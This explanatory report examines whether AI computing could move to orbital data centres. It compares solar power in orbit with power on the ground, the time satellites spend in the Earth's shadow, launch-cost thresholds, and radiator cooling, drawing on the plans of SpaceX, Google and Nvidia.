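# Moving AI computing into space: energy, cooling, cost, timing and control

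## What an orbital data centre is, and the argument for building them

An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites whose main job is general computing for users on Earth, which at present mostly means artificial intelligence. It carries the kind of chips used in data centres on the ground, powers them with sunlight, and sends the results down by laser or radio. SpaceX, Google, Nvidia and several smaller companies are working on them, but disagree about how soon they will pay off. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, opens *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) with a prediction by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that space will be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years. Travis Beals, who leads Google's project, told WXXI News in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026)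 that he expects it to take longer than five years.

### Three things it is not

Most satellites carry a computer of some sort, so an orbital data centre has to be defined by whom it computes for. A satellite that runs AI on its own pictures of the Earth, for instance to discard the cloudy ones before sending the rest down, is doing onboard processing. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells a small board called Jetson for onboard processing and a rack-sized computer called Kyber Galaxy for data-centre work in orbit. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes onboard AI, "space edge" satellites that compute close to the user, and a "space cloud" of satellites flying in formation as a data centre. The term orbital data centre fits the space cloud best.

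The boundary is a little blurred in practice, because the first customers for computing in orbit may well be other satellites. One early use proposed for Kyber Galaxy is spotting forest fires. The Russian-language article *«Кибергалактика» Маска и Хуанга получит солнечные панели размером с три теннисных корта* (2026) cites estimates from the imaging company Planet Labs that crews have a 98% chance of putting a fire out promptly if it is detected within half an hour, and about a 10% chance after an hour. Analysing the images in orbit saves some of that time. But spotting fires would use only a fraction of the capacity of a million satellites, and the companies' larger plans depend on serving people and businesses on the ground.

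Storing data on the Moon is different from computing in orbit. In March 2025 the company Lonestar sent a data backup device there. A backup can tolerate a delay of a few seconds, and it needs very little power, so the main problems of orbital computing, finding electricity and getting rid of heat, matter little.

The third neighbour, solar power beamed to Earth, is the most closely related to an orbital data centre. Isaac Asimov described the idea in a 1941 short story, in which sunlight is collected in space, where it is strong and steady, and the energy is transmitted to the ground. Bringing the energy down has always been the hard part. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper of Google's project, proposes taking the chips to the energy instead. Data then has to be sent down rather than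 power, and data is far easier to transmit.

### Where the satellites would fly

Nearly all the plans use low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where a satellite circles the planet in roughly 90 to 125 minutes. It is the cheapest region to reach, and signals get there and back quickly. But an ordinary satellite at these heights can spend about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, so it has to carry batteries to keep running.

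The dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids almost all of this. It passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun is always off to one side of the satellite. The extra pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the orbital plane, and at the right altitude and tilt it turns the plane exactly once a year, keeping pace with the Sun. Without the bulge, the plane would keep a fixed direction in space as the Earth travelled round the Sun, and a satellite that began the year above the day-night line would be crossing noon and midnight three months later. Google's design study uses such an orbit, at an average altitude of 650 km.

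This orbit also adds delay. A satellite that stays above dawn and dusk never passes over a place where it is noon, so a midday user near the equator would have a request relayed a quarter of the way round the world, which takes light some tens of milliseconds each way. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept the delay for the sake of the power.

### Training, inference and watts

AI computing consists of training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds. Thousands of chips share this work and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request may need only a few chips and is independent of the others, so a satellite carrying a single rack of chips could handle many requests alone. Forethought therefore expects orbital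 data centres to do only inference, at least early on.

Operators measure data centres in watts rather than chips, because a chip bought this year may do several times the work of one bought three years ago. The electricity supply, by contrast, is fixed when the site is built and is often the hardest thing to get. Watts are even more useful as a measure in orbit, where practically every watt that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a single number determines the size of both the solar panels and the radiators. A gigawatt of compute, enough AI hardware to draw one billion watts continuously, is the size of a very large data centre on Earth. Forethought puts the cost of the computing equipment alone at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, whether on Earth or in orbit.

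### What has flown

The computing hardware in orbit today is tiny compared with a gigawatt data centre. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100, a chip designed for data centres on the ground. Before the launch its chief executive, Philip Johnston, told IEEE Spectrum that the H100 was about 100 times as powerful as any graphics-chip computer previously in orbit. The ratio is that large partly because the earlier computers were so weak, since an H100 draws at most about 700 watts. Starcloud used it to run a version of Google's Gemini model and to train a language model, a first in space. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

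Google followed on 1 October 2026. Its programme, Project Suncatcher, had planned to begin with two prototypes by early 2027 (Kumari, *Project Suncatcher*), but the company then added an earlier and simpler test. Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced that the satellite, built with Planet, had gone up on a shared SpaceX flight. It is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Its solar arrays produce about one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, which adds that Google does not call the project a data centre in space. The chips answer simple queries for 15 minutes at a time, because the satellite cannot shed their heat for longer. Beals described the mission to WXXI News as "a very minimal test" of whether the chips run in space at all.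 It should last a year, and two more satellites are to follow in 2027 to test the laser connection between them.

### What companies plan

SpaceX plans a much larger constellation, Starmind, which could grow to a million satellites. The American regulator licensed it on 25 November 2026. Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026) gives the permitted altitudes as 500 to 1,002 km. The satellites would do the computing and send the results by laser to Starlink, the company's existing internet constellation, which would relay them to the ground.

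The design of the satellite, called AI1, has changed repeatedly, so published figures depend on the date of the article. In July, *SpaceX svela Starmind* (2026) gave its power draw as 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, with a span of 70 metres and a height of 20. In October Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink, told the International Astronautical Congress that each satellite would have 250 kilowatts. Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите* treats this as the average, with a peak of 275, and reports that the radiators grew from 160 to 230 square metres to match. By then the satellite had also grown to 75 metres across and 30 tall, according to ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*. The most recent figures, from 1 December 2026, are 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak (Heffernan 2026, *One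 Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*).

The December figures look right, although the source is a minor financial site. Each satellite's solar panel is supposed to cover about three tennis courts, or 780 square metres. SpaceX expects its silicon cells to produce 250 watts per square metre, which gives a little under 200 kilowatts per satellite. A panel of that size can sustain an average of 175 kilowatts but not 250, so Nicolls was probably quoting the peak. At that average, a gigawatt would take about 5,700 satellites, and the full million would supply 175 gigawatts.

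SpaceX seems to be designing the satellite around one rack of AI chips, and racks have been using more power, which would explain why the satellite grew so much in five months. The rack is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 graphics processors and 36 ordinary processors into one machine. Nvidia announced a version for space, Kyber Galaxy, on 1 December 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026), it has a third of the mass and volume of the original and weighs about 500 kilograms. Part of the saving comes from replacing four heavy blocks of 5,200 cables each with a single circuit board, light enough to carry in one hand. Pumped liquid carries the heat to radiators that unfold in orbit. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX and NVIDI Unveil Kyber Galaxy* reports Nvidia's stated performance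 of up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion low-precision operations a second. Other companies' satellites may also use the computer, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026).

Nvidia expects the first one to fly in 2027. Musk is targeting the third quarter of that year for the first Starmind satellites and 2028 to 2029 for volume production. As recently as July, the plan was for prototypes early in 2027 and series production by the end of that year.

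Other companies have filed or announced plans with much less engineering detail. Starcloud asked the American regulator in February 2026 to approve up to 88,000 satellites. Forethought also counts Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, among the entrants. Blue Origin announced a constellation of about 5,400 satellites called TeraWave in January, but TeraWave would carry data between data centres and other large customers and do no AI computing.

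### Many satellites or one station

One rack per satellite is enough for a good deal of inference. Larger workloads need many racks working together, and engineers have proposed two ways to connect them.

One design is to fly separate satellites close together and connect them with lasers. Google's study works through an example of 81 satellites inside a circle of one kilometre radius, with neighbours roughly 100 to 200 metres apart. Each satellite follows a slightly different ellipse, but all the ellipses have the same length and therefore the same period, so the satellites return to the same relative positions after each orbit. The cluster stretches and squashes twice per orbit. Google's researchers expect that correcting small disturbances will take only modestly more propellant than a single satellite needs to hold a precise position. Starmind also uses this design, with about ten much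 larger satellites per cluster.

The other way is to assemble a single large station in orbit from modules. Cables can connect its chips, as they do on the ground, so it does not need exceptional laser links. But at 250 watts per square metre, a gigawatt station needs four square kilometres of solar panels, far more than any rocket can carry in one piece. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that people or robots would have to assemble it in space, that it would have difficulty dodging debris, and that keeping it rigid would add mass. They prefer small satellites because a company can build one, test it, and add more.

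A middle option keeps the cables but gives up the giant station. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a single satellite made of a long line of panels, each with its own solar cells, chips and radiator. Copper wires half a metre long connect neighbouring panels at 800 gigabits a second, about the rate Google's laser demonstrator reached in one direction on a laboratory bench. A University of Pennsylvania group has proposed a loosely similar design, strung along tethers that the Earth's gravity keeps taut. For now, though, the companies with money and rockets favour linked satellites.

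### The argument for moving

Several computers already run in orbit. The open question is whether a large share of AI computing could move there by the late 2030s. Forethought makes a fairly careful version of this claim. It doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity in the 2030s could go there. The case has six premises.

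1. Power is better in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues credit a panel in the right orbit with up to eight times the yearly energy of one at mid-latitude on the ground. Forethought, which compares it with a panel at a good terrestrial site, gets three to five times. Since the supply hardly ever stops, the satellite also needs few batteries.

2. The heat can be shed. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so everything must leave as infrared light from radiators. Forethought puts the cost of this at 2 to 5% of the total, less than cooling costs on the ground. Nobody has yet flown radiators of the required performance at anything like the required scale.

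3. The hardware survives, and satellites can work together. Google's chips have come through a laboratory dose of radiation equal to five years in orbit, and its engineers have shown fast laser links on a bench. Broken chips are another matter, since no technician can go up and replace them. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks upkeep could be 10 or even 100 times as costly and complex as on Earth.

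4. Launch becomes cheap. Forethought puts today's price at about $1,500 per kilogram, and Google's researchers think it could reach $200 by the mid-2030s. The regulator allows a Starmind satellite at most four tonnes. If each weighs that much, a gigawatt weighs about 23,000 tonnes, and lifting it costs some $34 billion at the first price and under $5 billion at the second. The first figure is more than the computing equipment costs. Nearly everything here depends on Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket.

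5. Building on Earth gets harder. New data centres wait years for a connection to the grid, makers of gas turbines have long backlogs, and local opposition is growing. Nicolls gives this as a reason for Starmind. It is awkward for the argument that SpaceX applied in November 2026 for a permit covering about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells at a planned data centre in Texas.

6. Demand keeps growing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected in May to spend $180 to $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than six times the figure for 2022, and said that demand for AI services still exceeded supply. If that growth stopped, ground sites could probably meet the need and few companies would bother with rockets.

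These premises play different roles in the argument. Cooling, survival and networking are requirements, since a satellite that overheats its chips is worthless however cheap its launch was. Sunlight has to be weighed against launch, because the operator pays for the launch to get free power. Difficulty on Earth and rising demand decide how much anyone would pay to avoid building on the ground. The argument can therefore fail even if the satellites work, and a few years of quick permits and plentiful turbines would be enough. The sections that follow test each premise in turn, beginning with power.

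## Electricity: sunlight in orbit against power on the ground

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square metre that faces the Sun. About 1,000 watts reach the ground at noon under a clear sky, and panel makers rate their products at this level. Because of night, clouds and a low Sun, a solar farm at the good sites Forethought assumes averages 28 to 32% of its rated output over the year, while a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit averages 95%. The panel in orbit gains a factor of 1.36 from stronger light and 3.0 to 3.4 from steadier light. It therefore produces 4.0 to 4.6 times as much electricity over the year as the same panel on the ground, which is within Forethought's range of three to five.

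Google's figure that a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much energy in orbit as on the ground implies that the ground panel averages only 16% of its rated output. That is believable for a cloudy mid-latitude site, but a developer free to choose would put a solar-powered data centre somewhere sunnier.

### Time in shadow

The missing 5% in orbit is the Earth's shadow. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, work out the time a satellite spends in it from one angle, β, the height of the Sun above the plane of the orbit. When β is zero, the satellite crosses the full width of the shadow on every lap. As β grows, the orbit turns to face the Sun and the dark stretch shrinks. For a circular orbit, the fraction of each lap in the dark is

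f = (1/π) · arccos( √(1 − c²) / cos β )

where c is the Earth's radius divided by the radius of the orbit. At 550 km, c is 0.92, and with β at zero the formula gives 37%, or 35.6 minutes of a 95.6-minute lap. Once β passes 67°, the whole lap is in sunlight.

In a dawn-dusk orbit at 550 km, β falls below 67° for part of the year. The Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4°, so the Sun moves that far north and south of the equator, and the orbit itself is tilted about 8° from the poles. Around one solstice the two angles add up and β drops to 59°. The satellite passes through shadow on every lap for 97 days around that solstice. Without the axial tilt, β would stay well above 67°. The formula agrees well with data from satellites already in such orbits. The operators of PROBA-2, a European solar observatory at 725 km, report an eclipse season of about 80 days with up to 18 minutes of darkness per lap;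 Cooper and Nikas calculate 80 days and 18.3 minutes.

Their results below are for orbits that companies have proposed. SpaceX has not said that its near-polar satellites will use dawn-dusk orbits, but no other choice would suit a solar-powered computer.

| Orbit | Hours in shadow per year | Days with eclipses | Longest eclipse (minutes) | Time in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km, tilted 30° to the equator (SpaceX) | 3,160 | 365 | 35.8 | 64% |
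| 500 km, dawn-dusk (SpaceX) | 474 | 102 | 22.7 | 94.6% |
| 650 km, dawn-dusk (Google) | 338 | 87 | 19.7 | 96.2% |
| 1,000 km, dawn-dusk (SpaceX) | 130 | 55 | 13.0 | 98.5% |
| 1,400 km, dawn-dusk (SpaceX) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Satellites at 1,400 km could run all year without a break, but SpaceX's licence only covers orbits up to 1,002 km, and higher orbits also have more radiation and cost more to reach. SpaceX's application also includes orbits tilted only 30° to the equator. These are cheaper to reach and closer to most users, but satellites in them spend more than a third of their time in the dark.

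A satellite that passes through darkness needs larger panels as well as a battery, because the panels must run the chips and recharge the battery in the same sunlit stretch. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives the required panel output as the load multiplied by 1 + (1 − s)/(s·b), where s is the sunlit share of the orbit and b is the share of stored energy that the battery returns. If b is 0.9, a satellite in an ordinary 550 km orbit needs panels that produce 1.66 times its load. In a dawn-dusk orbit at the same height, the factor is 1.33 in the worst week of the eclipse season and 1 for most of the year.

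*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a megawatt of chips would need 4.9 to 9.7 tonnes of battery to run through a 35-minute eclipse. At that rate, the battery on a Starmind satellite would weigh roughly one tonne, out of the four that the licence allows. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit still needs a battery to cover its longest eclipse, which lasts 21.7 minutes, about 60% of the 35.6 minutes in an ordinary low orbit. The battery would wear much less, though, because it would be used less often. Forethought counts about 30,000 charges and discharges in five years for an ordinary low orbit, and a dawn-dusk orbit at 550 km would require about a quarter as many.

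The operator could also leave the battery out and pause the chips. At Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, computing equipment costs $25,600 per kilowatt, so idling 5% of the time wastes about $1,240 per kilowatt. Launching a battery at $250 per kilogram would cost some $600 to $1,200 per kilowatt, and the extra panel to charge it would add to that. Pausing looks like the better choice until launch gets a good deal cheaper.

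### Cheap cells that wear out

Radiation slowly damages solar cells, at a rate that depends on the material. Traditional spacecraft use cells with three layers of gallium compounds and germanium, each of which absorbs a different part of the spectrum. These cells turn about a third of the light into electricity and degrade very little. Those on the Gaofen-3 satellite degraded by about 0.18% a year, according to Forethought, while *Constellation-Level Power Allocation for LEO Space-Based Solar Power* (2026) assumes a more cautious 1%. But they cost $50 to $150 per watt, according to Nanowerk's *Radiation-tolerant perovskite solar cells could replace costly gallium arsenide in space* (2026), compared with less than 30 cents for silicon panels on the ground.

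Starlink satellites use ordinary silicon cells, and Forethought thinks orbital data centres should too. It assumes that the cells convert 20% of the light and lose 8% of their power each year, which leaves 0.92⁵, or 65.9%, after five years. An operator who still wants a full kilowatt then has to launch 1/0.659 = 1.517 kilowatts of panel, or 1.597 kilowatts after allowing for the 5% of the year in shadow.

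Silicon is so cheap that launching 60% too much panel hardly matters. Gallium cells for the same job would cost at least $55,000, about 46 times as much as the silicon panel. Their long life would be of little use, because the chips they power will be out of date after about five years.

The 8% may well be too pessimistic. It comes from data on very small satellites with little protective glass, whose cells lost 10 to 15% of their power in the first six months. Fraunhofer ISE's *Development of Shingle-Matrix Silicon PV Modules for LEO and GEO Satellites* describes silicon modules that keep 76% of their power after seven years, a loss of about 3.8% a year. With those modules, 1.28 kilowatts of panels would be enough. pv Europe reports that the makers based the 76% on qualification tests, and it has not yet been measured in orbit.

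### One kilowatt for five years

In a worked example, Forethought calculates the cost of supplying one kilowatt without interruption for five years. Its space panel resembles the one on SpaceX's newest Starlink satellite. The Starlink panel weighs 554 kg and produces 50.4 kilowatts, or 91 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, 1,597 watts of panel weigh 17.56 kg, and at 75 cents per watt they cost $1,198.

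There are two plants on the ground to compare it with. The cheaper one costs $5,590 and combines 3.5 kilowatts of solar panels ($2,975), twelve hours of batteries ($1,500), a gas turbine for bad weather ($715 with fuel and upkeep) and other equipment ($400). The other has no gas turbine, so its batteries have to last through several cloudy days. It costs $20,307, including $14,000 for 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries.

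| Launch price per kg | Cost of launching 17.56 kg | Panel and launch | Compared with solar and gas ($5,590) | Compared with solar and batteries ($20,307) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $26,340 | $27,538 | 4.9 times | 1.4 times |
| $250 | $4,390 | $5,588 | equal | 0.28 times |
| $50 | $878 | $2,076 | 0.37 times | 0.10 times |

The $250 threshold is the launch price per kilogram at which the two totals are equal: (5,590 − 1,198) / 17.56 = 250. Against solar with batteries alone, the threshold is $1,088. Forethought also models a stripped-down panel that weighs 8.43 kg and costs $752. It would match solar and gas at about $574 per kilogram, and would already be cheaper than solar and batteries at today's launch price.

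The launch-price threshold depends heavily on how many years the cost of the ground plant is spread over. The example uses five, although solar panels and turbines last much longer, and Forethought's own model of complete data centres spreads such costs over 20. If the batteries last ten years and everything else on the ground lasts 20, the five-year share of the cost is about $1,900, and the launch price has to drop to about $40 to match it. Interest at 10% a year raises the threshold to about $90, because it adds to the cost of equipment financed over such a long period. The $250 figure is therefore right for an operator who expects to abandon the site after five years, but too high for anybody else.

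### The price to beat

Levelised cost is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime electricity output. One kilowatt supplied continuously for five years is 43.8 megawatt-hours, so a cost of $5,590 works out to $128 per megawatt-hour.

That is a high price, and the break-even launch price falls as power on the ground gets cheaper. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a study for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that data centres that generate their own power pay about $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour. Forethought's panel would match that range at launch prices between about $210 and $360. The study also assumes a price of $87 per megawatt-hour for a typical data centre on the ground, which the panel would match at a launch price of about $150.

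The $50 threshold comes from comparing orbit with the cheapest power plants on Earth. At that launch price the kilowatt in orbit costs $2,076, or $47 per megawatt-hour, and about $38 if the operator can use the surplus that new panels produce. Forethought gives a range of $25 to $45 for its two panel designs, below any source on the ground today. But the figures for ground plants leave out the wires, storage and backup that turn a solar farm's output into steady power. No data centre can buy electricity around the clock at the price of the cheapest solar farm, so orbit does not have to beat that price.

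Agüera y Arcas and colleagues based their estimate on an existing satellite, the Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg and has about 28 kilowatts of solar panels. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt over its five-year life. American data centres spend roughly $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt on power each year. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so it shows that launch costs could stop being prohibitive but gives little evidence about which option is cheaper.

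### A small part of the bill

Even if electricity is cheaper in orbit, the saving may matter little, because electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Nishball and colleagues estimate that an hour's use of Nvidia's B300 chip in a ground data centre costs $2.37. The chip and its share of the servers and network account for $1.81, the building for $0.36, and all operating costs together for $0.21. Each chip, with its share of the equipment around it, can draw 1.9 kilowatts and runs at 80% of that, and cooling and other overheads add 35%. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to about 18 cents, which is most of the operating cost. Free power would therefore cut the cost of the hour by less than 8%.

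*When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) repeats a common and much larger figure, that electricity takes 40 to 60% of a data centre's annual expenses. Both figures can be true. The larger one is a share of yearly running costs, which exclude the chips, and the chips cost far more than the power.

An orbital data centre also needs no building, so it could save at most $0.57 per hour, about a quarter of the total. That saving has to cover the panels, the radiators, the rest of the satellite and the launch. The chips cost at least as much in orbit as on the ground. Forethought estimates that even at a launch price of $50 per kilogram, a kilowatt of power in orbit would be only about $3,500 cheaper than one from solar and gas on the ground, a saving equal to 14% of the price of the chips it powers.

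### What speed is worth

The best reply is that AI companies care more about getting power soon than getting it cheaply. Turyshev's benchmark for power on the ground is the time needed to deliver it. In the projections he uses, the average load of American data centres grows by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts every year between 2023 and 2028, and that power has to be delivered where the computers are. Nishball and colleagues estimate that bringing a 200-megawatt site online six months early is worth about $400 to $500 million, because a megawatt of AI computing can earn about $12 to $13 million a year. That is $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, more than the panel and launch cost combined in the $50 example.

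Being ready sooner still does not justify today's launch prices on its own. A Starmind satellite at its four-tonne limit would weigh about 23 kg per kilowatt, so a six-month head start would justify paying roughly $90 to $110 more per kilogram. To justify paying $1,500 more per kilogram, the satellites would need a head start of seven or eight years, which is longer than they are likely to last.

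Because electricity is a small share of the bill, operators on the ground can also afford more expensive power. An operator who generates power on site to avoid waiting for the grid might pay $170 per megawatt-hour instead of $87. That adds about 17 cents to the $2.37, or 7%, which a company that can sell every hour of computing will gladly pay. Orbital power therefore has to arrive sooner than an on-site gas turbine, not just sooner than a new grid connection.

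## Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

People often argue that cooling a satellite's chips is free because space is cold. In a June 2026 SpaceX video, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Musk said cooling is much easier in space than on Earth: "You can just radiate to a vacuum." SpaceX's web page for *Starmind* lists "Superior Cooling" among the satellite's advantages.

Space is cold, but it contains almost nothing to carry heat away. The vacuum insulates a satellite much as a thermos flask insulates coffee, so the satellite can lose heat only as infrared light.

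SpaceX has a stronger case on electricity. Data centres on the ground run chillers, fans and cooling towers, and Forethought estimates that even Google and Meta, among the most efficient operators, use 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling. A satellite needs to power little more than pumps, and SpaceX expects it to use about a tenth as much power for cooling. But it also needs a large radiator, which the operator has to pay to launch.

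### The heat balance of a panel

A radiator is a flat panel that coolant keeps warm. It emits infrared light from both faces, and it also absorbs some sunlight, some light that the Earth reflects, and some of the Earth's own infrared. Forethought writes the net heat it sheds, in watts per square metre of panel, as

P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(aS + σT_E⁴)

- T is the panel's temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273).
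- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.
- ε is the emissivity, the panel's infrared output as a share of the theoretical maximum. White spacecraft paint reaches 0.92.
- α is the share of sunlight that the paint absorbs, 0.09.
- S is the strength of sunlight, which Forethought takes as 1,366 watts per square metre.
- F is the share of the panel's view that the Earth fills, about 0.25.
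- a is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, 0.3.
- T_E is the temperature at which the Earth radiates, about 253 kelvin.

At 20 °C, each square metre of panel emits 770 watts from its two faces combined. It absorbs 123 watts of direct sunlight, 9 watts of reflected light and 5 watts of infrared from the Earth, so it loses a net 633 watts. At 40 °C the net loss is 866 watts.

The last term of the formula should use ε in place of α, as Turyshev does, because white paint reflects sunlight but absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it. This change alone lowers the results to 585 and 818 watts. But Forethought also assumes that one face is in full sunlight, while SpaceX intends to fly its radiators edge-on to the Sun, which removes almost all of the 123 watts. If the panel is edge-on to the Earth as well, the Earth fills about a quarter of the view from each face, and the panel absorbs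 about 125 watts in all, mostly infrared. The net results are then 645 and 878 watts, within 2% of Forethought's.

A kilowatt of chips needs about 1.1 square metres of radiator at 40 °C. Powering those chips takes four square metres of solar panel, at the 250 watts per square metre that SpaceX expects, so the radiator is the smaller of the two structures.

### From the chip to the panel

A radiator's heat emission grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller. By Forethought's formula, a panel at 80 °C sheds 1,485 watts per square metre, 2.3 times as much as at 20 °C. Designers would like to run the radiator as hot as possible, but the chips limit how hot it can get.

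Heat flows only from a hotter place to a cooler one. It passes from the silicon through the chip's packaging into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. A pump moves the warm liquid to the radiator, where it gives up its heat to the panel, and the heat spreads out to the panel's edges. The temperature has to fall a little at every step. Turyshev adds the drops up:

chip temperature = radiator temperature + drop in the packaging + drop at the cold plate + drop along the loop + drop within the panel

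A radiator at 77 °C would leave hardly any room for the temperature drops between chip and radiator. Forethought estimates that modern chips slow themselves down at 83 to 85 °C and that the coolant is 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, so it caps the coolant at 40 to 60 °C. The integrated-panel study, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, uses a higher limit of 105 °C for Nvidia's Rubin processor but allows for a bigger drop between chip and coolant, and it also arrives at 60 °C. It estimates that with coolant at 85 °C, the processor would have to cut its clock speed from 2.05 to 1.35 gigahertz.

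Pumping faster reduces the temperature drop along the loop. Carrying 120 kilowatts of heat in water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 2.9 kilograms of water a second. Limiting the warming to 5 degrees doubles the required flow and more than doubles the pump's power, because faster flow also meets more resistance in the pipes.

A heat pump, the machine inside a refrigerator, could let the radiator run hotter than the coolant by moving heat from one to the other. Forethought considers this and concludes that it is not worth the trouble, and a rough calculation supports that. If the coolant stays at 40 °C and the radiator runs at 80 °C, then for each kilowatt of chip heat, a pump that achieves half the theoretical efficiency uses 0.26 kilowatts of electricity, which also becomes heat. The radiator shrinks from 1.14 to 0.84 square metres, but the satellite needs an extra square metre of solar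 panel to run the pump. Even a perfect heat pump would need half a square metre of extra solar panel to save 0.4 square metres of radiator.

### Can AI1 cool itself?

The June version of SpaceX's AI1 satellite, designed for 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, had radiators with an area of 110 square metres, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. That figure could be the area of the panel, with both faces radiating, or the total radiating surface of a panel half that size. By the heat balance, the design works only on the first reading, which gives twice the radiating surface.

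A heat load of 120 kilowatts spread over 110 square metres is 1,091 watts per square metre. If 110 square metres is the area of one face of the panel and both faces radiate, the panel has to run at about 55 °C, which ordinary chips can just work with. If 110 square metres is the whole radiating surface, the panel has to run at 112 °C, which is hotter than the chips can run.

Judging by Musk's figures in the video, the 110 square metres must be panel area with both faces radiating. He described double-sided radiators that shed about 1,400 watts per square metre, which over 110 square metres comes to 154 kilowatts, almost exactly the peak load. A single face would need to be at 136 °C to emit 1,400 watts per square metre.

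Radiating 1,400 watts per square metre is ambitious even for a double-sided panel, which would have to run at about 75 °C. Musk called it "a very achievable goal". It is achievable for the radiator alone, but it looks out of reach when the radiator has to cool Nvidia's current chips, except during short peaks that the coolant can absorb.

The satellite has since grown, and its radiators now measure 230 square metres. SpaceX has not said how it counts the new area, so the table gives both readings.

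| AI1 version and load | Heat (kW) | Radiator area (m²) | Panel temperature if both faces radiate | Panel temperature if the area counts each face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, average | 120 | 110 | 55 °C | 112 °C |
| June, peak | 150 | 110 | 72 °C | 133 °C |
| Latest, average | 175 | 230 | 30 °C | 81 °C |
| Latest, peak | 250 | 230 | 55 °C | 112 °C |

If SpaceX still counts panel area, the new satellite can run at its peak with panels no hotter than the old one needed for its average. The satellite may need this large improvement, because the temperatures in the table assume that only the Earth blocks the radiator's view. Turyshev also allows for the satellite's own structure, which in his example reduces the radiator's effective view by 15%. With that loss, the June design would average 69 °C, which is hotter than desirable, and the latest one would average about 43 °C.

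### How heavy a radiator is

Nishball and colleagues call cooling "the largest structural constraint for orbital compute". They cite the International Space Station, whose 325 square metres of radiators cost $340 to $500 million and shed 70 kilowatts. That is about half the heat of one current rack of AI chips. They concede that the technology is about 30 years old and that the price includes a lot of waste. Forethought starts from the same radiators, which shed about 13 watts per kilogram, but concludes that cooling is unlikely to be a major bottleneck.

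Nishball and colleagues agree with Forethought on the physics, but they look at what engineers have built, while Forethought calculates what engineers could build with today's materials. Their estimates, given below, differ widely.

| Radiator | Heat shed per kg | Mass per kW of heat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 W | 77 kg | In orbit |
| Carbon composite panels (NASA Marshall) | about 90 W | 11 kg | Tested on the ground |
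| Forethought, at 20 °C | 175 W | 5.7 kg | Calculated |
| Forethought, at 40 °C | 360 W | 2.8 kg | Calculated |
| University of Pennsylvania tether design | about 400 W | 2.5 kg | Preliminary design |

The bottom row comes from *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Each two-kilowatt node has a water loop and a two-by-three-metre radiator that weighs about five kilograms, and the electronics are at about 80 °C. The water also flows through a housing around the electronics, where it helps block radiation.

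The Station's radiators are a poor guide because they are heavy and run cold to keep a crew comfortable. They shed only 215 watts per square metre and 13 watts per kilogram, which implies a weight of about 17 kilograms per square metre. Forethought assumes 3.6 kilograms per square metre for a carbon-fibre panel at 20 °C and 2.4 for a lighter one at 40 °C, including pipes and pumps. It expects a thirteenfold improvement in heat shed per kilogram, with higher temperatures and lighter panels each accounting for a good part of it. Without any improvement, a gigawatt of compute would need 77,000 tonnes of radiators, more than three times what a gigawatt of Starmind satellites may weigh in total.

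Forethought estimates that radiators make up 8 to 13% of the mass of an orbital data centre and 2 to 5% of its cost. The most pessimistic estimate it found is 60% of the mass. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre for radiators, including structure and protection against debris, so Forethought's panels are near the light end.

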